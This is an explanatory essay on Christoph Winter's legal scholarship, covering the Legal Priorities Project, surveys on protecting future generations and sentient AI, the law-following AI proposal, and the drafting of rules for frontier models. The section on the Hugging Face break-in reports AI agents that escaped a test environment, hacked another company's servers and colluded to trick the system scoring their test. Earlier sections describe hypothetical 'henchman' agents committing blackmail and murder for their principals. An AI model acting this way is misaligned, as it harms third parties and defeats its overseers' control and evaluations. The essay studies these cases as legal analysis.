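# Christoph Winter on law-following AI and legal tools for AI risk

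## Christoph Winter's career and his case for legal research on long-term risks

Christoph Winter is a legal scholar who studies how law can reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). He is Assistant Professor of Law and AI at the University of Cambridge and founding director of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation that began as the Legal Priorities Project (LPP). His most important work for AI governance, all co-written, is a proposal that developers build AI agents to refuse illegal acts and a set of papers on how lawmakers should word rules for the most capable models. He has also been a legal adviser on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to LawAI's *Prof Christoph Winter*, and *Dr Christoph Winter*, a profile from the Cambridge policy centre CSaP, lists him as an adviser to the EU AI Office.

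Both strands build on the older, broader idea that legal scholars should choose their questions by what is at stake for the long-term future. This idea draws on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. The idea is largely concerned with existential risk, the risk of an event that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. An AI agent is an AI system that acts through a computer to reach goals. AI alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably do what it ought to do, which includes deciding what that is.

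Winter trained as a lawyer in Germany and became an assistant professor of law at ITAM, a university in Mexico. His ITAM profile lists the first state examination and a doctorate from Humboldt University of Berlin, a master's degree from King's College London, and studies at Harvard, Princeton and Sydney. While at ITAM, he also held a research position in psychology at Harvard. An early article dealt with behavioural economics and the decisions of EU courts, and he later wrote about AI judges.

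The idea for the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) arose in autumn 2018 in the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School, whose members try to use evidence to work out how to do the most good. Winter led the project. According to its launch announcement, his co-founders were Cullen O'Keefe (then at OpenAI), Eric Martínez (MIT) and Jonas Schuett (Goethe University Frankfurt).

### The 2021 research agenda

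In January 2021 Winter, Schuett and eight colleagues published *Legal Priorities Research*, an agenda for the field they hoped to found. It first argues that legal scholars should rank possible research questions before choosing one. Some problems are far larger than others, so the good that research can do depends heavily on the choice of project, which they think legal scholarship neglects. In a 2021 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project*, Winter said scholars should set priorities "ideally using first principles and evidence based reasoning". He meant using law to tackle the world's biggest problems, rather than working on the biggest problems within law.

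He also kept this claim separate from longtermism. "You can prioritize differently," he said, provided you are open about your assumptions. A scholar could accept the ranking exercise and still rank access to justice for people alive today first, because prioritizing future generations requires a separate argument.

The agenda's introduction argues for legal research on long-term risks. The National Academies reprinted it, along with the chapter on AI, in *Charting a Responsible Future in AI and Biosecurity* (2023), a briefing packet for a US webinar. According to the introduction, people alive today benefit from the knowledge, growth and institutions that earlier generations built, and would normally hand on more. But the same growth of knowledge has produced technologies, beginning with nuclear weapons, that could prevent later generations from existing at all. The introduction cites COVID-19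 as evidence that institutions cope badly with such threats. Scientists read the virus's genome within days and soon had a vaccine, yet most national and international bodies failed to contain the spread. A worse pandemic, natural or engineered, could follow, and so could a disaster from AI or runaway climate change. The introduction infers that the present may be a very unusual moment, in which people now alive decide whether there will be a future for anyone else. It concludes that the failure of current political and economic systems to represent the interests of those future people "calls for fundamental legal change".

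The last step of the argument is the briefest. A danger can be real even if lawyers can do little about it, and engineers or diplomats might do more with the same effort. Winter conceded part of this in the interview, saying he was still looking into how much litigation could add to technical work on AI safety.

The project looked for problems that were large, neglected and open to progress, and chose AI, synthetic biology together with other biological risks, and institutional design. A fourth strand, meta-research, covers questions that arise while setting priorities, such as whether to work on international, comparative or national law. Space governance and animal law also met the criteria, but the project wanted more research before ranking them against the other areas. It acknowledged that hardly anyone in its own field, longtermism, looked beyond the human species, and called the separation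 between longtermism and animal law a mistake on both sides.

The case for legal research on AI rests on expected stakes and on neglect. Winter and his co-authors cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at 10%, and Robert Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, who put the chance of a serious catastrophe between 1% and 10%. They warn readers to take such numbers "with a grain of salt", and their argument requires only that the risk be high enough to take seriously. They also report a "general consensus in prioritization research" that AI is among the world's most pressing problems. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the three writers they cite for it all wrote for organisations in or close to effective altruism. The claim of neglect was easier to check, since in 2021 they could name only a handful of legal works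 on AI's long-term effects.

The chapter divides the dangers of AI into accidents, misuse and structural risks. Structural risks are harms that AI does by destabilising its surroundings, for instance by setting off a race in which developers cut corners on safety. The chapter lists legal questions under each heading, including whether liability could deter existential accidents, where constitutional law limits the state's use of facial recognition, and whether existing criminal law already punishes someone who raises the risk of an existential accident. Another question, how far the law itself can stand in for the values that developers should give an AI system, bears directly on Winter's later work.

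In the interview, Winter expanded on the criminal-law question using the example of arson. Someone who burns down a house with a stranger inside gets extra punishment even if the stranger escapes, because the fire put a life at real risk. Some legal systems go further and punish the arsonist even if the house was empty, because he risked somebody being there. Winter thought that building transformative AI without making sure it would not go horribly wrong "might already fit this criterion". His later work also looks first at existing law. He complained that people debate new rules for a technology before checking what current law already requires.

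### Surveys of lawyers and the public

According to the agenda, human intuitions lag behind the danger. Winter and Martínez then surveyed people, and they describe two of their surveys in *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (2022), an essay on the German legal site Verfassungsblog. "Legal longtermism" is the view that law and legal institutions ought to protect the far future. In both surveys, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much their country's legal system protects the welfare of various groups, and how much it should.

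The first survey went to legal academics at leading universities, mostly in English-speaking, common-law countries. It had 516 participants, 88.6% of them professors and 80.4% at least somewhat liberal, according to a summary by Riley Harris. They thought the law should protect people living more than 100 years from now roughly as much as they believed it protects people alive today, but estimated that it gives those future people only about a third of that protection. More than half saw some legal basis for such people to sue in at least some cases, and over two-thirds did for people living within the next 100 years, although no court has let future generations bring a claim. The respondents still wanted more protection for the present generation than for later ones.

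The second survey, reported in *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* (Martínez and Winter, 2021), covered the US public. Martínez and Winter recruited 1,069 adults through the online platform Prolific, using its criteria for a representative sample, and kept the 1,061 who passed an attention check. Participants rated nine groups, including AI that can feel pleasure or pain, which they were asked to assume exists. On legal status, they also judged whether a group includes at least some "persons" and whether it should have standing, the right to bring a lawsuit, in at least some possible cases.

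| Group | Protection now (0–100) | Protection wanted (0–100) | Includes persons (% agreeing) | Should have standing (% agreeing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in the jurisdiction | 61.9 | 93.7 | 90.7 | 90.6 |
| Environment | 40.4 | 84.8 | 54.0 | 60.5 |
| Non-human animals | 40.8 | 73.0 | 48.1 | 47.7 |
| Future humans, up to 100 years ahead | 34.4 | 70.0 | 64.1 | 43.8 |
| Humans outside the jurisdiction | 38.6 | 67.8 | 80.2 | 71.3 |
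| Unions | 50.2 | 67.7 | 74.6 | 82.2 |
| Future humans, over 100 years ahead | 24.9 | 63.0 | 61.8 | 41.4 |
| Sentient AI | 23.8 | 50.0 | 33.4 | 34.9 |
| Corporations | 79.7 | 48.1 | 54.0 | 66.7 |

Sentient AI came last on both questions of status, with about a third of respondents in favour. Martínez and Winter infer that most people do not think the capacity to feel pleasure and pain is enough for legal rights. Liberals wanted more protection for sentient AI than conservatives did and were more likely to count some of it as persons, but the two groups did not differ significantly on standing. A later survey, *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), reports what it calls the first nationally representative data on the topic, so the 2021 figures are best read as early results from an online panel.

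In the Verfassungsblog essay, Martínez and Winter conclude from the two surveys that legal longtermism is "not merely an esoteric philosophy but rather a democratic mandate".

The figures are a weak basis for a mandate. Participants wanted more protection for eight of the nine groups, all except corporations, but they rated each group separately and never had to make the trade-offs that a legislature with limited money and time must make. Support was also lower when the question was more concrete, with only 41.4% willing to let people of the far future sue in at least some cases.

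The ranking also depends on how the gap between actual and desired protection is measured. In the survey of the public, the essay's claim that the gap is widest for far-future people holds if the desired rating is divided by the actual one. If the actual rating is subtracted from the desired one, the environment has a wider gap, at 44 points against 38 for far-future people. The choice of measure matters more for sentient AI. Martínez and Winter write in the 2021 article that its gap exceeds that of virtually every other group, which is true of the ratio, but in points it ranks seventh of nine. The ratio for sentient AI is also unreliable, because participants were guessing how well the law protects a being that does not yet exist.

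Even perfect data on what people favour would not settle what the law should do. Martínez and Winter acknowledge this in the 2021 article, the more careful of the two texts. They call their question descriptive and note that scholars disagree about how far lay judgments should shape law. The answer depends largely on whether one sees law as a democratic or a technocratic enterprise. Only a reader who already holds the democratic view can move from the survey to a reform, and the results then support more protection for sentient AI, but by some route other than personhood or standing. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations* (2023), Martínez and Winter went further again, saying that the surveys bear on the "validity of legal longtermism as a jurisprudential theory".

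The surveys still support a more modest claim, that concern for distant generations is not peculiar to philosophers. Martínez and Winter suggest that legal longtermists should therefore spend less effort on persuading people of the principle and more on turning it into policy. They add that the law should take account of known biases, such as the tendency to overvalue the present and to ignore the scale of a problem. This is slightly at odds with the talk of a mandate, because it means accepting people's intuitions about the goal while distrusting nearly all their intuitions about how to reach it.

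### Whether law can reach the far future

Legal research on long-term risks would be pointless if nobody could tell what a law will do in a hundred years. Philosophers discuss two versions of this worry. One, called cluelessness, is that the remote consequences of an act may be so tangled that nobody can say whether they are good or bad on balance. The other, called washing out, is that an act's effects fade until they make no difference.

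A reader of the Verfassungsblog essay restated the worry as a legal objection. The reader argued that climate and similar systems are complex and respond to human interference, so a rule meant to help may do harm. A legislator who cannot define what violates a duty of "securing the future" can write little more than a mission statement, which courts can hardly apply. The reader cited Article 20a of the German constitution, which commits the state to protecting the natural foundations of life for future generations. The reader added that moral views also change, and law usually changes more slowly, so today's lawmakers would be guessing what people will value later.

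Martínez and Winter respond to this worry with their survey of academics. In it, 74.5% of respondents agreed that there are feasible and predictable ways for law to influence the future at least 100 years from now. For 1,000 years, 40.9% agreed, which was still more than the share who disagreed.

This reply is weak because it reports what legal academics believe about the power of law, and they have a professional reason to think well of it. Nobody has checked their forecasts over a century. Their answers are also inconsistent. More of them thought that environmental law could protect the further future (55%) than thought that law in general could (41%), though environmental law is part of law. Winter called this one of the funniest results in the interview and suspected the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a specific claim likelier than the general one that contains it. Harris instead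 thinks the abstract question led experts to underrate the law. Under either explanation, the result changed by 14 percentage points depending on how the question was worded.

The historical record is mixed. Ancient Roman law still shapes many civil-law systems, as Harris notes, but written constitutions last only about 16 years on average, according to Hear This Idea. About 81 constitutions in force protect future generations, but Winter warned that such protections often fail in practice. Nigeria and South Sudan, for example, wrote funds for future generations into their constitutions and never set them up. He thought the strongest real protection came from constitutions that extend environmental rights, such as Germany's, which the sceptical reader had cited as a mission statement. His best guess, and he stressed that it was a guess, was that lawyers should tie the rights of future people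 to those of people now alive. On the point about changing values, he answered that if moral concern keeps widening, as historical trends seem to suggest, broad constitutional wording can widen with it in a way that a narrow rule cannot.

In the same interview, Winter distinguished laws that protect future generations in general from laws that guard against a specific risk, and this distinction supports a better reply than the survey does. Lawyers don't need to forecast the year 3000 to write a law that prevents an engineered pandemic in the next ten years. The law has to work for those ten years, and if it does, there will be people afterwards. Lawyers still have to predict its effects over that shorter period, since a badly designed safety rule can fail or backfire within a decade. LPP later took much the same approach in its own work.

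### From the Legal Priorities Project to LawAI

The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) spent part of its effort recruiting people to the field. In 2022, its one-week Summer Institute drew 473 applicants, 85% of whom had little or no previous contact with longtermism, and admitted 35, according to LPP's review of that year. LPP also ran a summer research fellowship and a writing competition on cost-benefit analysis and catastrophic risk, with prizes from $2,500 to $30,000. By the end of the year, its Law & Longtermism Network had roughly 300 members and its newsletter had about 1,000 subscribers. LPP had more difficulty recruiting senior researchers, hiring one person from 79 applicants for four senior posts.

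LPP began turning to AI in 2022, and announced in the review that AI risk would become central in 2023. It gave several reasons. Researchers now expected transformative AI much sooner, which the project had not foreseen two and a half years earlier. ChatGPT and its successors had made lawyers and policymakers take AI seriously. Specialists were starting to agree on useful measures that required legal work, such as safety evaluations and controls on computing power. Another reason was that officials and legal academics had grown wary of anything labelled longtermist after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism. LPP also judged that further research on general protection for future generations would bring diminishing returns, and it cut back on surveys of law professors.

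When asked which long-term problems legal measures could help with, 84% of those professors were hopeful about climate change and 56% about AI, the lowest figure for any area in the survey. In 2021, Winter attributed the gap to people knowing far more about how to limit climate change than about how to solve alignment. LPP therefore based its choice on how large and near the danger was, and went against the experts' view of where law works best.

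Along with its new focus, LPP proposed a different way of judging laws. Under its Most Important Case Hypothesis, most of a law's effect on society may come from how it performs in a few extreme cases, regardless of how it performs on average. A rule on laboratory safety could be a nuisance in thousands of ordinary cases and still be worth having if it stops one pandemic. LPP wanted to work with forecasters to estimate such effects, and it admitted that the hypothesis might fail entirely. Martínez, Winter and Piotr Bystranowski were also planning experiments in which real judges would decide the same catastrophic-risk cases under different laws. The experiments would show how judges' decisions change with the wording of a law, and so address the objection about prediction more directly than a poll of professors does.

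The review also said that LPP would focus on US law, because a US company was the most likely to build transformative AI first if timelines were short, and that it would write more reports for decision-makers and fewer academic papers. The project later took the name Institute for Law & AI. In *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, the institute's staff describe work that is much less philosophical than the work of 2021. They talk to officials about what they need and turn "vague wish lists into concrete text". The institute still studies broader questions. According to one of its blog posts, its Legal Frontiers team has two lines of research, one on international regulatory institutions and the other on AI agents and the rule of law.

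## The proposal that AI agents be built to obey the law

Winter's main work on AI agents is *Law-Following AI* (2025), a *Fordham Law Review* article he wrote with Cullen O'Keefe and Janna Tay of LawAI and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School. *Law-Following AI* argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal acts, even when the agent's principal (the person or body it acts for) orders them or would profit from them. It uses the term "law-following AI" (LFAI) for both these agents and the policy of requiring them. The article develops and partly revises an idea that O'Keefe first set out on his own in a 2022 sequence of forum posts of the same title.

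The authors want agents to comply rigorously with a broad set of important laws, such as the central parts of constitutional law, criminal law and basic tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful harm), rather than obey every law perfectly. They leave open which laws belong in the set, and whether an agent may sometimes do something that it judges might be illegal. They think the case for law-following AI is strongest where an agent exercises government power, and they are unsure when the law should require it elsewhere.

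The agents Winter and his co-authors have in mind can do anything a person can do at a computer, as competently as a human expert. No such agents existed when they wrote. They accept that a statute would need a less demanding definition, since an agent that could do most of those tasks would raise most of the same problems. Earlier legal scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few specific rules into code. The 2025 proposal relies instead on current models' ability to read laws in ordinary language.

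### AI henchmen

The opposite of a law-following agent is what the authors call an AI henchman, which is loyal to its principal and breaks the law whenever that serves the principal's interests on balance. They compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because he could lose the whole shipment in a traffic stop. If the risk of getting caught falls or the potential gain grows, the reason to obey disappears. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a similar "bad man", who cares only about what the law might do to him. A law-following agent would instead act like someone who accepts legal rules as binding.

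AI henchmen could be better at crime than human accomplices. A henchman would have no reason to betray its principal for a lighter sentence, its memory might be erasable, and it would lack the impulsiveness that gets many offenders caught. It might also hide its crimes from its principal, who could then plausibly deny knowing about them. The paper illustrates what could happen with two hypothetical cases. In one, a criminal gang's agent finds a 16-year-old who has boasted online about his cryptocurrency gains and blackmails him out of $90,000. In the other, a president secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election rival, and they hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. The paper does not predict that AI agents will make crime more common overall.

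They argue that nobody should expect agents to obey the law by default. Developers have not solved intent-alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably do what its principal intends, so a principal who wants a lawful agent may still get one that breaks the law. Even if developers solved this problem, an agent would commit crimes for a principal who intended them. Some customers would prefer such an agent, since every legal constraint puts the principal at some disadvantage, and developers would then have less reason to build lawful agents.

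The point about dishonest principals holds however good the technology gets. The point about unsolved alignment raises a problem for the proposal itself, because developers who cannot make an agent reliably follow its principal's wishes may be no better at making it follow the law. Winter and his co-authors acknowledge that LFAI is a form of alignment and depends on progress there.

### Legal duties without legal personhood

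The law currently imposes duties only on persons, and AI agents are not persons. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, a shorter piece that Winter did not co-write, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) compare telling AI to follow the law to telling cows or rocks to do so.

The Fordham article proposes making AI agents "legal actors". For an entity to be one, the law must attribute actions to the entity itself and impose duties on it. The law need not give it any rights, so a legal actor does not have to be a legal person. The law already protects some people who have few or no duties, such as young children and people in comas. The only precedent the authors give for the reverse, duties without rights, is slavery, which they mention for completeness and reject as a model. They treat whether AI systems might deserve legal protection as a separate question, and cite Winter's survey on sentient AI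 there.

They argue for imposing duties on AI agents because an agent can reason about a rule and change its behaviour to follow it. Courts rightly blame the stabber and not the knife. But if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its own blade, they think it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

This idea drew criticism from both sides in August 2025, when LawAI brought more than forty scholars to Cambridge for a workshop on LFAI. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants worried that talk of legal actors would draw attention away from the companies that build the systems. The Fordham article had anticipated this worry, arguing that developers and users are creating and directing a new kind of actor, and that recognising this makes their own responsibility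 clearer, including a duty to ensure that the agent follows the law.

Other participants thought the idea did not go far enough. They argued that a court might have to give an agent some rights, such as counsel, an appeal and certain defences, to judge fairly whether it has violated a duty. The workshop report accepts this point, which complicates the idea of duties without rights, but maintains that agents could have far fewer rights than most legal persons.

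LFAI may not need the new category. A legislature could require developers to build agents that refuse any act that would be a crime if a human did it. The duty would fall on the developer, and courts would use human conduct only as the standard for what the agent must refuse.

### The objection that AI has no intent

Under many laws, whether a person has committed an offense depends on what they intended or knew. For example, making a false statement to get someone's money is usually a crime only if the speaker knew it was false or ignored the risk that it was. Some scholars hold that AI systems have no intentions, and if they are right, an AI agent could never break such a law.

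O'Keefe and colleagues partly dispute the premise. On one view, an intention is largely a disposition to act in ways that further some end and to avoid what would frustrate it, and a machine could have that without feeling anything. Their main reply, however, is practical. Courts cannot look inside human minds either, so they infer intent from the circumstances, and they attribute intent to corporations even though philosophers object. The authors suggest several kinds of evidence that courts could use for AI agents:

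- **Outward signs.** A court could presume that an agent "knows" any information someone gave it for the task. The principal's instructions and the developer's training methods would be evidence of what the agent intended.
- **Stated reasoning.** Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If an agent wrote that an action would cause a certain result, this is good evidence that it knew. The authors warn that such text may not reflect what really drove the model, so the absence of a guilty thought proves less.
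- **Study of the model's internals.** Researchers in interpretability try to relate the mathematics inside a model to concepts people understand. Their methods might one day show whether an agent foresaw a consequence and treated it as a reason to act.

The paper does not choose between these and suggests that courts could weigh them together. It also notes that a designer can often ignore the mental element. For example, an agent that never makes a false statement when trying to obtain someone's property cannot commit this kind of fraud, whether or not it has the required mental state.

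This last reply is the most convincing for the design of agents, but it has a drawback. Intent requirements keep honest mistakes from being crimes, and an agent without that protection would have to be more cautious than an honest salesperson. The authors suggest a softer test based on whether a reasonable person with the agent's information and abilities would have expected the harm.

The Cambridge participants were open to this practical approach. In a poll, they split evenly on whether human mental states are inner facts that a court tries to discover or simply the best explanation of how someone behaves. For AI, most favoured some version of the behaviour-based view, although many remained sceptical of attributing mental states to AI systems.

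### Government power

The authors' strongest argument for LFAI concerns AI agents that take over the work of government officials. The law does more than punish companies and governments after they do wrong. US states grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes, and directors who deliberately make a company break the law violate their duties to it. Soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders, and the FBI and the armed forces generally do not accept convicted felons. The authors argue that AI agents doing officials' work should meet a comparable standard.

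An elected leader who wanted to become a dictator would need soldiers, police officers and civil servants to carry out the plan, and some of them might refuse. Workers outside the government could also resist, which would make a coup less profitable. Replacing these people with obedient AI would weaken, and perhaps remove, that check. Human subordinates also risk prison if they break the law, while an AI henchman's main reason to obey it is to keep its principal out of trouble.

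This argument requires only enough brave officials to make a coup risky, not a majority. But it depends on who controls the agents, because a leader who could retrain law-following agents, or quietly replace them with henchmen, would meet little resistance from them. The requirement therefore protects people only if someone outside the leader's control inspects the agents. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress could do this by funding government AI agents only if the government first proves, using a specified test, that they follow the law.

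Most abuses of power happen far below the level of a head of state, and the Fordham article gives an example from a prison. A prisoner must take a medicine every day for a month or his eyesight will be permanently damaged. After he says something disrespectful to a guard, the warden decides to make an example of him and forges a note from the prison doctor telling the pharmacist to stop the medicine. The prisoner tries to get an emergency court order, but his lawyer cannot return the call until the next day, and he suffers the permanent damage.

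If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him under Section 1983, a federal statute that lets people claim damages from state officials who violate their constitutional rights. The Supreme Court has clearly held that officials may not intentionally interfere with prescribed treatment, so the warden probably cannot claim immunity. The example assumes that the state itself is immune, but states usually pay the damages their officials owe, so the prisoner will probably be compensated.

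Suppose that an AI agent runs the prison and forges the same note. Section 1983 applies only to a "person", so the prisoner cannot sue the agent. The agent therefore owes no damages for the state to cover, and the state is still immune from a direct suit. The medical staff believed the note, and an honest mistake does not ordinarily support a claim under the statute. The prisoner has no remedy for the same injury.

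The authors do not discuss a suit against the officials who put the AI in charge, though the prisoner would probably have to show that those officials had themselves ignored the danger. A legislature could also fill the gap by letting victims sue the government directly, as the authors suggest Congress could do for the federal government. The example is therefore better evidence of a gap in current law than of a need for LFAI in particular. But damages would not restore the prisoner's sight, and a law-following warden would not have forged the note.

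Governments could avoid these problems by using few or no AI agents. The authors take no firm position on when that would be right, but they are sceptical of it as a general policy. Capable agents could improve public services. Officials may also need trusted AI systems to oversee private ones that have become too capable for people to check unaided. If foreign rivals adopt agents, a government that has held back may feel forced to follow. LFAI would let the state use agents in prisons, policing and the military while guarding against abuse.

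The argument about foreign rivals also counts against LFAI, because a government that must prove that its AI agents follow the law will adopt them more slowly. The authors call this perhaps the most significant objection to their proposal. They are optimistic that careful design can address it, but leave that work to later research.

### Liability, prior approval and other tools

Lawmakers can enforce LFAI with ex post rules, which apply after an agent has caused harm or broken the law, or with ex ante rules, which apply before anyone deploys it. They can combine the two, as they do for drivers, who need a licence and must pay for damage they negligently cause. The duties could fall on people who develop, possess, deploy or use AI agents.

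A mild ex post rule would treat using an AI henchman as careless in itself and make the user pay for any resulting injury. A stricter rule would hold principals liable for their agents' wrongs, much as employers are liable for their employees'. The state could also fine people whose henchmen break the law without harming anyone. O'Keefe and colleagues support a role for such rules but doubt that they are enough when the stakes are high. Investigators may struggle to detect a sophisticated agent's lawbreaking or to prove that it caused the harm, some companies will be unable to pay, and immunity protects governments. O'Keefe was blunter in the title of a 2022 post, "Don't Rely on Vicarious Liability".

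Under prior approval, an agent would have to reach a minimum score on a test of law-following before anyone could deploy it. Winter and his co-authors are most enthusiastic about this for sensitive government roles. They hesitate to apply it to private agents, because a badly designed approval system could restrict innovation and personal liberty, and strict limits on who may possess powerful agents could create other dangers. A milder rule would require developers to disclose which laws they instruct their agents to follow and how reliably the agents comply. Any approval system would depend on the quality of its test, and Winter and his co-authors could cite only early attempts at one.

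Without punishing anyone, contract law could let people cancel disadvantageous contracts that a henchman led them into. Courts could likewise set aside government directives that henchmen had issued. These remedies would reduce the profit from using a henchman, but they would help only victims who find out that they dealt with one, and they could not undo a physical injury.

Hardware checks would apply earlier. Manufacturers might design AI chips that run only agents certified as law-following, much as Apple uses its hardware to control which apps an iPhone can install. Congress could then require the government to run its agents only on such chips. Like prior approval, this depends on trustworthy certification, but it would be harder to evade because the chips would not run uncertified agents.

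The Cambridge participants disagreed about whether liability would give private companies and individuals adequate incentives. Some thought that rules adapted from employers' or corporate liability could do so, and noted that markets and existing law also constrain both groups. The sceptics' main concern was insurance. AI developers already insure themselves against claims by third parties, so liability makes them more careful only if insurers price the risk accurately or help to reduce it. Insurers do not seem to have improved security practices in cybersecurity, arguably a similar field. Some now sell policies specifically for AI, but nobody yet knows whether they can gather the data to do better.

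Participants agreed much more widely about government AI agents. Few disputed that liability will deter these agents less than it deters human officials. LawAI hosted the workshop, so the participants were not a random sample of legal scholars, but they freely criticised other parts of the proposal. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan make a similar distinction between private and government agents. They have no strong opinion on how to regulate private agents, but insist on LFAI for agents that exercise the state's most coercive powers at home, such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment.

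### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 bears on the dispute over private companies, though the Fordham article and the workshop report predate it and so don't discuss it. OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone 2026). The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt 2026) reports that agents had worked together for days to trick the system that scored their test. The agents fit the warning that a badly aligned agent may break the law even when its principal does not want it to. They were not henchmen in the Fordham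 article's sense, because OpenAI had not told them to attack anyone.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety. He calls OpenAI a public nuisance under state law and accuses it of unfair and unlawful business practices (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices he considers risky. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the break-in.

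The suit partly supports the view that liability can work for private companies. Bonta could bring his claims without any law that treats AI agents as legal actors, and they concern the company's conduct rather than the agents' intent. But he sued four months after the break-in, and he alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give full details. If true, this supports the authors' warning that lawbreaking by AI agents can be hard to detect from outside. Bonta is also using an ex post lawsuit partly to obtain safeguards that an ex ante rule could have required from the start.

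Prior approval would have come too late if it were required only for deployment, because the agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. To prevent a similar break-in, lawmakers would have to impose duties on developers that cover internal testing.

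## Rules for companies that develop the most capable AI models

A law that puts safety duties on AI developers must state which developers and models it covers. Winter co-wrote three papers on this problem in 2024 and 2025 and was a legal adviser on the European code that spells out such duties. LawAI's 2026 publications on US policy are separate work by the institute.

### When a rule's wording fails its purpose

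The most general of the three papers, *The Governance Misspecification Problem* (2024), borrows its central idea from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers wanted an AI agent to win a boat-racing video game, but they rewarded it for scoring points because points were easier to measure. The agent learned to drive in circles collecting bonuses, crashing into other boats and never finishing the race. Points were a proxy, or stand-in, for what the researchers wanted.

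Lawmakers use proxies for the same reason. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour stands in for safe driving. It bans some safe driving (overinclusive) and allows some dangerous driving (underinclusive), but it is still a better rule than "drive safely" because drivers and police can easily apply it. Winter and his co-authors therefore accept some mismatch between a proxy and the rule's purpose. They use "governance misspecification" for cases where a rule relies on a proxy that fails to serve that purpose.

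One of their examples is the US limit on supercomputer exports, which was meant to stop other countries from using the machines to design missiles and nuclear weapons. The government defined a supercomputer by its speed, and in 1991 the limit was 195 million theoretical operations per second. Commercial computers made outside the US soon became much faster, so the rule hurt American sellers while doing less and less for security. The Clinton administration raised the limit six times between 1994 and 2000, eventually to 85,000 million. By then, buyers could link cheap, unrestricted computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so a limit on single machines could not work. The government kept the measure until 2006.

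The paper suggests several remedies. Lawmakers can sometimes do without a proxy, as Congress did when it banned agreements in restraint of trade. Where they need one, they can state the rule's purpose in its text, so that courts interpret the proxy according to that purpose. They can also require regular reviews and let an agency update the rule quickly. Winter and his co-authors admit that there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work, and that agencies often treat reviews as a formality.

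Agencies can update rules quickly. After the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, the chipmaker Nvidia modified its chips to comply and kept selling them there. A year later the department announced a rule against the modified chips, and it took effect within a week. But an agency also needs the power to change what it measures. In the supercomputer case, officials repeatedly updated the speed threshold, and the rule still failed because speed per machine was no longer a good measure of the danger.

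### Defining a "frontier model"

Many AI laws and bills single out "frontier models", roughly the most advanced general-purpose models. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024), which Winter also co-wrote, compares ways to define them. Lawmakers care about risk, but nobody can yet measure a model's risk well. Capabilities are easier to measure, though only after training, and standard tests often measure them badly. Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is easy to count, and developers can estimate it in advance. But it is a proxy for capabilities, which are a proxy for risk, and according to the paper, definitions this indirect can easily stop serving their purpose.

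Another option is to define frontier models by how poorly regulators understand them. US law already treats chemicals this way, with special rules for any substance not on a list of known ones. A model would leave the frontier category once regulators understood its capabilities and risks. The drawback is that somebody would have to decide when regulators understood enough, or find another proxy for their understanding.

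Two versions of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, show how much the wording matters. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The second test guarded against underinclusion by covering efficient models that needed less compute. The final version dropped this test and required that the training compute also cost more than $100 million. This cost threshold guarded against overinclusion by exempting models that became cheap to train as the price of compute fell.

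A US agency that wants to revise such a definition faces further obstacles. It must usually publish a proposal and answer public comments, which takes several months to several years. Under the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, courts no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court also requires clear permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic or political significance.

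Winter and his co-authors imagine an agency that has regulated AI based on compute for ten years when someone invents a powerful kind of AI that needs little of it. If the agency then added a capability test, a court might strike the test down, even though Congress had told the agency to keep its technical conditions up to date. They advise Congress to authorise such changes explicitly, but warn that a very broad authorisation would let unelected officials make a large political choice and might itself be open to challenge.

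### What a compute threshold can do

A compute threshold is a legal trigger based on the amount of computation used to train a model. For today's language models, a common rule of thumb estimates this amount as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or word fragments it learns from. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token, plus about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

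For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The model is above a threshold of 10²⁵ and below one of 10²⁶. Lawmakers have used both figures:

| Measure | Threshold (operations) | Effect of the threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Model presumed to pose "systemic risk"; the Commission can also designate others | In force |
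| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Model counts as a frontier model | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developer must report to the government | Revoked in 2025 |
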